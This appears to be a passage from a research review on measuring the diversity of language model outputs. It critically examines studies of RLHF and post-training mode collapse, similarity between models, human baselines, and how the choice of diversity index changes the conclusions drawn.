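An early study that kept the two levels apart is by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a reward model to predict which of two outputs people prefer, then uses its scores as rewards. The study compared SFT and RLHF versions of LLaMa 7B that summarise Reddit posts. For each of 500 posts, the researchers drew 16 summaries at temperature 1 and calculated two kinds of score:

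- **Per-input diversity:** the diversity of the 16 summaries of one post, averaged over the posts.
- **Across-input diversity:** the diversity of a set containing one summary of each post.

The study used three measures of diversity: expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, embedding distance, and a score that rises when sentences contradict each other and falls when they entail each other. On the first two, the RLHF model had much lower per-input diversity than the SFT model, but only slightly lower across-input diversity. The third showed no meaningful difference at either level.

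A smaller gap across inputs is expected because the posts differ, so competent summaries of them must differ too. Pooling all the summaries would not have changed this much. Each of the 8,000 summaries shares its post with only 15 of the other 7,999, so the average distance in the pool depends almost entirely on pairs from different posts. A model that wrote the same summary 16 times for every post could score as well as one that never repeated itself. Measuring per-input diversity therefore requires a separate calculation.

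Kirk and colleagues interpret the small fall across inputs as evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards one style whatever the prompt. They also tested a method that draws 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest reward. On the same two measures, its diversity across inputs was similar to or higher than the SFT model's, so selecting for reward is not enough to explain the fall.

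The results held for a second model family, OPT, at several sizes, but initial experiments with general instructions found no meaningful differences. Kirk and colleagues suspect this is because the measures are suited to outputs of about a sentence. They also point out that RLHF models write longer answers.

### Likeness between models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, treated models as the sites. They used GPT-4o to select questions with many acceptable answers from 37,426 that people had asked GPT-4. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, has 26,070 open-ended queries. About 58 percent ask for creative content and 15 percent for brainstorming, and a query can belong to several categories.

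The main experiment used 100 of the queries, with 50 responses to each from more than 70 models. The paper covers 25 of these models in detail. The experiment measured the average cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings.

- **Within a model:** the average similarity of the 50 responses exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases.
- **Between models:** the average for a pair of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different companies, scored 0.81.
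- **Between queries:** responses to different queries had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2.

Some of the overlap was word for word, as when two Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." By these averages, a model's outputs resemble each other more than they resemble those of other models, although the abstract presents similarity between models as the more pronounced effect.

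The comparison with responses to different queries shows very little, since any two sensible answers to one question share a topic. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues built a stricter comparison from responses to the same query that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent exceeded 0.8. The corresponding figure in *Artificial Hivemind* is 61 percent, for a sampling method meant to increase variety. Real convergence therefore remains, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

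Raw similarities this high also keep beta close to 1. Suppose similarity averages 0.85 within models and 0.76 between them, close to the published figures. The similarity-sensitive effective number of order 2 is 1 divided by the mean similarity, so 25 models would count as 1.11 distinct models. Even if no two models ever shared an idea, the similarity between them would still be about 0.71, and beta would rise only to 1.19.

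In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026), 16 models from ten families each wrote interpretations of 15 fictional psychotherapy cases. The average Vendi Score was 1.69 for the 16 models together and 1.43 for repeated runs of a single model. This suggests that the other 15 models added little diversity, but all the texts followed one template of 600 to 800 words, which raises similarity regardless of the interpretation. The two scores are also not true gamma and alpha diversity, because the baseline comes from only one model.

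Sorting answers by content avoids the problem of scale. In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, responses to a request for a metaphor about time appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new responses from 15 models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80 percent of them and a weaver in 14 percent. In 2,150 of the original responses, the figures were 90 and 3 percent. The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, but the responses converged on one metaphor, if anything, more strongly than it implied.

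Among the 617 new responses that gave a single metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86. This is the gamma diversity, and alpha diversity can't be less than 1, so the 15 models amount to fewer than two distinct models on this prompt. Time was one of the least diverse of the 12 topics tested, so other topics would probably give a higher number.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried rewording the prompt. They measured effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix. When the prompt told each model that it was a poet who avoids clichés, the average effective rank within a model rose from 17.4 to 28.9, and that of the pool rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The pool's larger gain suggests that the models also became less alike. However, 50 responses can't have an effective rank above 49, which may have limited the gain within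 single models. The evidence for new ideas is weaker, since the effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could be due to chance.

### One-word answers from 105 models

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids embeddings by asking for answers that a program can match exactly. In the census, 105 models were each given 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", eight times per prompt. Oak made up 95 percent of the trees named, and hammer made up 95 percent of the tools. When the models were simply asked to pick a word, 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity". In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer accounted for at least 80 percent of the responses.

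The instruction to use one word doesn't seem to create the convergence, since oak still came first in 95 percent of replies without it. Word frequency doesn't explain it either. The models' most popular answer was also the most common in general English, among all the answers they gave, in only 14 categories. Models that avoid the favourite also tend to agree on the alternative. For example, mustard made up 91 percent of the condiments other than ketchup.

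Each model gets a score for how unusual its answers are among the other models' answers. For a single answer, the score in bits is

surprisal = −log₂((times other models gave it + 1) ÷ (number of other models' answers + number of distinct answers))

Each additional bit means an answer is half as likely to come from the other models. Averages ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft. In eight attempts at a prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 gave 1.2 distinct answers on average and Phi-4 gave 5.0.

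Surprisal mixes variety within a model with difference from other models, because a model that samples widely will sometimes give rare answers. The correlation between surprisal and the share of distinct answers was 0.85. Parikh separated the two by repeating the census at temperature 0. The score of WizardLM-2, a community-tuned model, fell from 3.04 to 0.94, the lowest of all, so its usual first choice was the same as everyone else's. Claude Fable 5 showed the opposite pattern when asked to name a cheese. It answered gouda in all eight runs, while other models favoured cardinal cheddar, so on that prompt it had no variety of its own but added to the variety of the group. The temperature setting had no effect on 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model. For these, Parikh scored each model's most frequent answer instead, and Claude Fable 5 remained well above Claude Sonnet 5 (1.81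 versus 1.08).

Exact matching makes the convergence hard to dismiss as a measurement artefact, but the census covers only a narrow kind of output. Two models that both output "oak" might still write very different stories about an oak tree.

### The choice of human baseline

If 80 percent of answers compare time to a river, whether that share is high depends on how often people would make the same comparison. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and people asked to complete "as busy as a" would also often give the same answer as each other.

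People also have alpha, beta and gamma diversity. Alpha is the diversity of one person's repeated answers, and gamma is the diversity across many people who each answer once. NoveltyBench and many other studies compare a model's alpha with a human gamma, which suits some questions but not others.

| Question | Model answers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does one widely used model narrow what people read? | Many from one model | One each from many people |
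| Do different models offer different views? | One each from many models | One each from many people |
| Is a model more repetitive than a person? | Many from one model | Many from one person, on separate occasions |

Parikh makes the comparison in the middle row. The human answers come from a study in which American undergraduates listed members of various categories. The census counts only the first item each person named and each model's most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with full human data, the models had 2.2 effective answers and the people had 8.9. Because each person or model contributes a single answer, alpha is 1 and these totals are also betas, so the 105 models were as varied as 2.2 models with no answers in common.

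The match is imperfect because the students were listing as many items as they could rather than choosing one, and they were a narrow group. Asked for a country, 66 percent named the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others. A broader population would probably have given more varied answers on most prompts. An advantage of the student data is that they date from around 2004, so no chatbot wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but discarded it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

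Sample sizes should match as well. *Growing a Tail* (2024) compared ten runs of each model with ten people. On three questions, entropy averaged over groups of models was 2.1 to 2.9, compared with 4.6 to 4.7 for the people. The people's replies barely overlapped, so larger samples of both would probably have widened the gap.

Combining several models doesn't necessarily close the diversity gap between models and people. In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025), people and models listed words that begin with a given letter. People produced 476 distinct words. Simulated groups that combined several models averaged 179 distinct words from a similar total number of words, fewer than the 226 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced alone.

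The choice of baseline matters most when researchers use a model in place of survey respondents. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gave GPT-5-mini descriptions of people and repeated each request. The variance between runs was 0.098, only about 12 percent of the 0.808 variance among real people that the descriptions left unexplained. Even a higher variance between runs would have measured the model's randomness rather than differences between individuals.

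A model may be able to predict variety that it doesn't produce. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on psychology experiments, sampled ten answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and also asked it directly how people's answers would be distributed. In the vast majority of experiments, the direct prediction was closer to the human distribution than the sampled answers were.

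## What the measures show about post-training

Researchers use the word "collapse" for three changes in a model's output. Types can disappear, which lowers richness. One type can come to dominate, which lowers evenness. Or the types can grow more alike, which raises similarity. One change can occur without the others, and most diversity measures don't show which one happened.

### Three kinds of collapse

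Suppose a model names ten unrelated dishes equally often. The table shows how four measures change if the model stops naming five of the dishes, if one dish makes up 55 percent of the answers, or if all ten dishes remain but the similarity between every pair rises to 0.5.

| | Richness | Hill number, order 2 | Mean distance, self-pairs included | Vendi Score, order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 10 |
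| Five dishes disappear | 5 | 5 | 0.80 | 5 |
| One dish dominates | 10 | 3.1 | 0.68 | 5.3 |
| The dishes grow alike | 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 5.3 |

Richness falls only when dishes disappear. The Hill number of order 2 also falls when one dish dominates, but it ignores similarity. Mean distance and the Vendi Score fall in all three cases, so a drop in either doesn't show which kind of collapse occurred. The last two rows have the same Vendi Score at every order because both produce one eigenvalue of 0.55 and nine of 0.05. A researcher who wants to know what changed needs richness, a Hill number of higher order and a similarity-sensitive measure, all computed from the same outputs.

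Real models can show several changes at once. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, when asked to write about a famous physicist, models named only about 6 percent of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia page. In this case most types were missing, and one of those that remained, Einstein, dominated the rest.

Diversity measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) trained the small model GPT-2 on its own output for nine rounds. In samples of 13,000 words, the number of distinct words fell by 24 percent. But the most common words, mainly function words, took a smaller share of the text, and the order-2 entropy rose by 0.91 bits, which is an 88 percent rise in the effective number of words. The experiment used self-training rather than post-training and measured the diversity of words rather than answers,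 but it shows that two researchers could report opposite trends from the same texts. Srivastava also found that fine-tuning on human writing can produce the same split while the model gets better at predicting text, so the split alone isn't a sign of damage.

### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues traced diversity through each stage of post-training. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model and 12 other versions from three lines of training.

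- **Think** (three models) learned from about 2.3 million worked examples of reasoning, written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RL followed.
- **Instruct** (three models) went through the same three stages, with about 2.2 million SFT examples from a wider range of sources and no reasoning traces. Its SFT started from the Think SFT model, not from the base model.
- **RL-Zero** (six models) skipped SFT and DPO. Each model went straight from the base model to RL, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a mixture.

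The 15 tasks cover summaries, code, reasoning, instructions, stories and questions on which people's values differ. Most tasks have 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers removed the Think models' reasoning and scored only the final answers. They used four measures: expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), mean pairwise embedding distance, the Vendi Score and an entailment score. The entailment score is near 0 if the outputs imply each other, near 1 if they are logically unrelated and above 1 if they tend to contradict each other.

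The next table shows how mean distance changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value and averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Instruct's diversity changed less directly than the table suggests, because Instruct started from the Think SFT model. Diversity first fell by 62 points, and the second round of SFT then restored 24 of them. Some of the restored diversity was of little use. For summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, mean distance rose from 0.083 to 0.223, but the share that an LLM judge preferred to the reference summary fell from 97 to 20 percent. For Reddit posts, both diversity and quality rose.

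RL-Zero's 93 percent is only weak evidence that RL does little harm to diversity, because these models had also changed little in other ways. They solved 50 to 61 percent of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for Think, and a judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. In the experiments by d'Aliberti and colleagues, RL narrowed the range of correct answers.

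None of the four measures sorts outputs into types. The study therefore shows that answers to a prompt became more alike on average, but it cannot show whether some answers disappeared, one became dominant, or different answers converged.

### The link to training data

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep early loss of diversity to its training examples. Two teacher models from related families give similar answers, and a model trained to imitate them will reproduce that narrow range.

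Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give this explanation some support. They define mode collapse relative to a target, such as the answers of a human population. Let C be the mean similarity of two answers drawn independently for the same prompt. Its reciprocal, 1/C, is the Leinster–Cobbold number of order 2. The collision ratio is

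R = C for the model ÷ C for the target

An R of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as the target, and an R below 1 means it is too varied.

Four small instruction-tuned models were fine-tuned on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough examples, the ratios of all four came close to 1. On programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them towards 1 from both sides. SFT therefore pulls a model towards the diversity of its examples, as the two-teacher explanation requires, and has no built-in tendency to reduce diversity.

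Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two values of C is at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the model. This divergence is a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another. For long answers, it adds up over hundreds of tokens and can easily exceed 1. The bound is then useless because the two values of C can never differ by more than 1, so the experiments are better evidence. A ratio of 1 doesn't mean the answers are right. If 60 percent of people say yes and 60 percent of a model's answers are no, the ratio is still 1.

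The Olmo 3 comparison is weaker evidence about data. Instruct and Think differ in their data sources, but also in their starting models and number of SFT rounds, and Instruct lacks reasoning traces. The paper also reports that Think lost more diversity during SFT on all 15 tasks, although its detailed results show Instruct losing more on two. Both lines ended with about a third of the base model's diversity, so the data may affect when diversity falls more than how far. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same prompts, one with answers from two teachers and the other with answers from ten.

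### Switching off the reasoning

Think models reason in writing before they answer, and this format might make their answers less diverse. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section so that the models answered immediately. They report that diversity didn't recover on any task and conclude that the loss of diversity lies in the model's weights, not in the format.

The detailed results support this for most tasks but not for summaries.

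| Task | Mean distance, with → without reasoning | Preferred to reference, with → without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.161 → 0.323 | 38% → 13% |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.091 → 0.220 | 98% → 50% |
| BBC articles (XSum) | 0.092 → 0.167 | 96% → 74% |

On Reddit posts, the model without reasoning regained 84 percent of the distance it had lost. Quality fell sharply on all three tasks, so much of the regained variety may consist of bad summaries. Across the other 12 tasks, the average distance was 0.118 both with and without reasoning. This is good evidence that the format isn't the main cause, but it is not conclusive, because the model was trained to reason first and answering without reasoning departs from that training.

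### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

For the six tasks whose answers a program can check, Karouzos and colleagues measured mean distance twice, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones, when there were at least two. If distance falls among all answers but not among correct ones, the model has only stopped making varied mistakes. The fall among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers gives the share of the lost diversity that is real narrowing. The next table applies this calculation to the published results for the base model and the final Instruct model.

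| Task | Fall, all answers | Fall, correct answers | Share that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable rules (IFEval) | 0.195 | 0.178 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.089 | 0.062 | 70% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.094 | 0.061 | 65% |
| Python problems (MBPP) | 0.222 | 0.138 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.097 | 0.058 | 60% |
| Python problems (HumanEval) | 0.318 | 0.032 | 10% |

The paper's own summary gives similar figures for most tasks: 83 percent for IFEval, 57 to 64 percent for mathematics and less than 10 percent for HumanEval. But it gives 38 percent for MBPP. Since 38 and 62 add up to 100, the text may have swapped the two shares.

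The HumanEval figure is the least reliable because the base model rarely solved these problems. Its success rate is 1.6 percent in one of the paper's tables and 18 percent in another, compared with 81 percent for Instruct. The base model's correct answers therefore come from a small and probably easier set of problems. The other tasks are also affected, though less, because training changes which problems have two correct answers to compare.

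On school mathematics, the base model's correct answers had a Vendi Score of 1.7 and Think's had 1.3. This comparison probably understates the narrowing, because the score tends to rise with the number of outputs and Think had about 15 correct answers per problem, compared with about 8.5 for the base model.

Whether the narrowing matters depends partly on how people use the model. Majority voting over 16 attempts raised the base model's accuracy on school mathematics from 56 to 80 percent, but it raised Think's only from 93.0 to 93.4 percent. Think had little room to improve, so a fairer comparison uses models of equal accuracy. On algebra, an RL-Zero model and Think without reasoning both solved about 49 percent of problems at the first attempt. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as varied, and 7 points for Think without reasoning.

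Voting helps when the wrong answers differ from one another. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that variety among correct solutions determines how much it helps, but that variety can't be the direct cause, because all correct solutions to an algebra problem give the same final answer. Varied correct solutions probably indicate that the attempts are more independent, which would make the wrong answers vary more too.

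### Where the measures disagree

The four measures give very different accounts of the same stories.

| Measure | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Vendi Score | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Entailment score | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 |

The Think model's stories are more than three times as diverse as the base model's when measured by EAD, but 63 percent less diverse when measured by embedding distance. The entailment score hardly changed, which means little for fiction because two stories rarely imply each other even if they share a plot. Across all 15 tasks, including those other than stories, Think's EAD rose on ten and its embedding distance fell on every one.

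Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the post-trained models express the same content in varied words. Another possibility is that the base model repeated itself within each story. EAD pools all 16 outputs, so a model that repeats itself scores badly even if its stories have nothing in common. EAD also falls as texts of this size get longer. The paper's check on length averages over all 13 models, so it doesn't show whether the base model wrote more. Length also affects Canopy Entropy, which rose on stories in some fine-tuned models.

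In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared narratives more directly. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, along with four human stories for each, and had ten models write two stories per prompt. An automatic judge compared one story with two others and chose the one with the more similar narrative, based on themes, actions and outcomes. When one of the two came from the same source as the first story, the judge chose it 31 percent of the time if the source was human and at least 63 percent of the time for every model. The judge agreed with human annotators in 82 percent of cases, close to the 86 percent agreement among the annotators.

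Three of the ten models were the SFT, DPO and RL stages of Olmo 3 Instruct, and the SFT stage had the lowest self-similarity of all ten. This fits the fall in embedding distances for Instruct's stories, from 0.28 after SFT to 0.20 after RL, and suggests that the plots themselves became more alike. But Thennal D K and Hatzel left out the base model because its stories were incoherent. If the base model's stories were also incoherent in the study by Karouzos and colleagues, its score of 6.9 includes a good deal of nonsense, and the loss of worthwhile variety is smaller than the scores suggest.

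### One loss on three scales

Even measures that agree on the direction can disagree on the size of a loss. Averaged over the 15 tasks, mean distance fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think, and the Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. These averages can also be converted to the Leinster–Cobbold number of order 2. With 16 outputs, the base model's value is

1 ÷ (1 − 0.32 × 15/16) = 1.43

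The last row of the table and the comparison of percentages do not appear in the paper; they were calculated here from the reported averages.

| Measure | Base | Think | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.32 | 0.12 | 62% |
| Vendi Score, order 1 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 47% |
| Leinster–Cobbold number, order 2 | 1.43 | 1.13 | 21% |

All three rows come from the same outputs and embeddings, yet post-training removed a fifth, a half or almost two thirds of the model's diversity, depending on which row is reported.

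In the meteorite example, an unconverted index made a very large loss look very small. Here the unconverted index, mean distance, shows the largest loss because it starts low and can fall to 0, whereas an effective number can't fall below 1.

The 21 percent figure is no more accurate, because high similarities between answers to the same prompt keep the Leinster–Cobbold number close to 1 both before and after training.

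One way to allow for the different minimums is to subtract 1 from the Vendi Score and the Leinster–Cobbold number, which leaves only the variety beyond a single repeated answer. The resulting values fell by 67 and 70 percent respectively, close to the 62 percent fall in mean distance. The fall is large on all three measures after this adjustment, although no single percentage is very reliable.

The scale can also change which task appears to have suffered most.

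| Loss from base to Think | School mathematics | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 70% | 63% |
| Vendi Score, order 1 | 38% | 62% |
| Leinster–Cobbold number, order 2 | 12% | 39% |

Mathematics lost more diversity than stories by mean distance, but stories lost far more by either effective number. Someone deciding where to protect diversity would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the measure.

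### Matching the temperature

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 0.6, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1. Using the same temperature for all models can distort the comparison because it changes some models' outputs more than others'. At 0.6, a 50:50 choice between two tokens stays at 50:50, while a 90:10 choice becomes about 97.5:2.5. A low temperature can therefore widen the gap between a varied model and a narrow one, but it can also shrink the gap if the varied model's diversity comes from many unlikely tokens, which become even less likely.

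As a check, the researchers sampled the base model again at its recommended settings, which raise the temperature from 0.6 to 1 but restrict each draw to the most likely tokens that make up 70 percent of the probability, instead of 95 percent. This raised its mean distance from 0.323 to 0.368. Compared with Think's 0.117, the loss would be 68 percent instead of 64 percent on these unrounded averages, so the choice of 0.6 did not create the collapse. But the check does not isolate the effect of temperature, because a higher temperature tends to increase diversity while the tighter restriction on tokens tends to reduce it. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, diversity was lower at the recommended settings.

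Raising the temperature doesn't simply undo post-training either. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out that temperature keeps the ranking of tokens at every step, so it can't favour an answer the model ranks low. For most models in that study, the share of valid outputs held steady up to a temperature of 1.5 and then collapsed. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that an OLMo model needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the entropy of its training data, and that its text at that temperature was lower in quality than the data. Thennal D K and Hatzel also report that changing the temperature did little to make stories less alike.

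*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that low temperature and instruction tuning both reduce entropy and make the model worse at predicting human text. The effect of temperature was similar across model sizes, but the effect of instruction tuning varied. It would be fairer to sample each model at many temperatures, plot diversity against quality and compare the models at equal quality.

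### Grammar and vocabulary in two generations

In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) measured the diversity of grammatical constructions and of lexical types (detailed classes of words, such as "transitive verb with a noun phrase as its object"). They used a program with a hand-built grammar of English to identify the constructions and lexical types in each sentence. The researchers then calculated two ecological indices, Shannon entropy and the Gini–Simpson index, which they call the Simpson index.

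One study compared the opening paragraphs of New York Times articles with paragraphs that models wrote from the same headlines and first three words. The older models are six base models from 2023: Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B and four sizes of LLaMA. The newer ones are six instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and three sizes of Qwen 2.5.

- **Grammar:** the journalists used more varied constructions than any model, and the newer models used less varied ones than the older models.
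- **Vocabulary:** the older models had the most varied lexical types, ahead of the journalists. The newer models were much less varied.
- **Change over time:** the journalists' writing hardly changed between 2023 and 2025.

The newer models also used a narrower range of punctuation. GPT-4o wrote few quotations, which are common in news reports. Gude and colleagues suggest that newer models leave out names, dates and other specifics because this reduces the risk of factual errors.

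The title's question about alignment remains open, because the two groups of models differ in much more than post-training. The older models continued a text, while the newer ones were told to act as a professional journalist and write a single paragraph of two or three sentences. The newer models' sentences averaged 26 to 30 tokens, compared with 18 to 19 for the older models, and the share of short sentences fell from more than a third to at most 4 percent. Having fewer fragments and short quotations would reduce grammatical variety, whatever caused the drop. Testing the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model on the same headlines would separate the effect of post-training from these other differences.

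The indices also limit what the results can show. Both combine richness with evenness, and neither accounts for similarity. Gude and colleagues don't convert them to effective numbers, so the size of the fall is hard to interpret. And each model wrote one paragraph per headline, so the study measures variety across prompts. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF affected this kind of variety much less than variety among repeated answers to one prompt.

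### Three years of creative prompts

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) looked for a trend over time across 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The models answered 100 open-ended prompts from Infinity-Chat and took the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a shoe. Each model answered each prompt once, at temperature 1. The researchers sorted the models into nine release periods and, within each period, averaged the embedding distance between answers to the same prompt by models from different providers.

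On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the Infinity-Chat prompts, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that the trend didn't depend on a few models, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per provider in each period, and the slope was negative every time.

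The direction of the trend therefore holds across different choices of models, but the decline on Infinity-Chat is small. The fitted slope implies a total drop of about 0.013, or 4 percent, over the nine periods. The larger decline was measured on only ten objects. It was also measured by embedding each model's whole list of uses as a single text, so newer models could look more alike because they lay out their lists in the same way. Patel and colleagues leave checks on response length and structure to future work.

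With only one answer per model, the study also can't show whether models from different providers became more alike or each model became more repetitive. Two identical models that choose at random from many answers would usually give different ones. If both later always gave the same answer, the distance between their answers would fall to zero, although the models had been identical all along. In ecological terms, the study tracks something close to gamma diversity, whose decline could come from a fall in alpha or beta diversity. The study also compares whole models over time, so it doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

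This decline can be real even though it seems to conflict with *What and Whose Knowledge?*, which found that claims became more diverse over successive releases in most model families. Suppose two older models each make five claims about a topic and two newer ones each make 20.

| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Claims by each model | 5 | 20 |
| Claims that both models make | 2 | 14 |
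| Distinct claims in total | 8 | 26 |
| Share of a model's claims that the other also makes | 40% | 70% |
| Beta (total ÷ claims by each model) | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Each newer model makes four times as many claims as an older one, and someone who reads both newer models' answers still learns more than someone who reads both older models' answers. But the newer models overlap more, so a measure that compares whole answers would probably show them converging.

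The two studies also used different prompts. *What and Whose Knowledge?* asked for information and deliberately left out creative writing, while the Alternate Uses Task asks for inventive uses of everyday objects. A model could learn to give more detailed accounts of the Berlin Wall while its ideas for using a shoe became more predictable. Splitting the Infinity-Chat answers into claims and comparing them between providers would show whether both trends hold for the same outputs.
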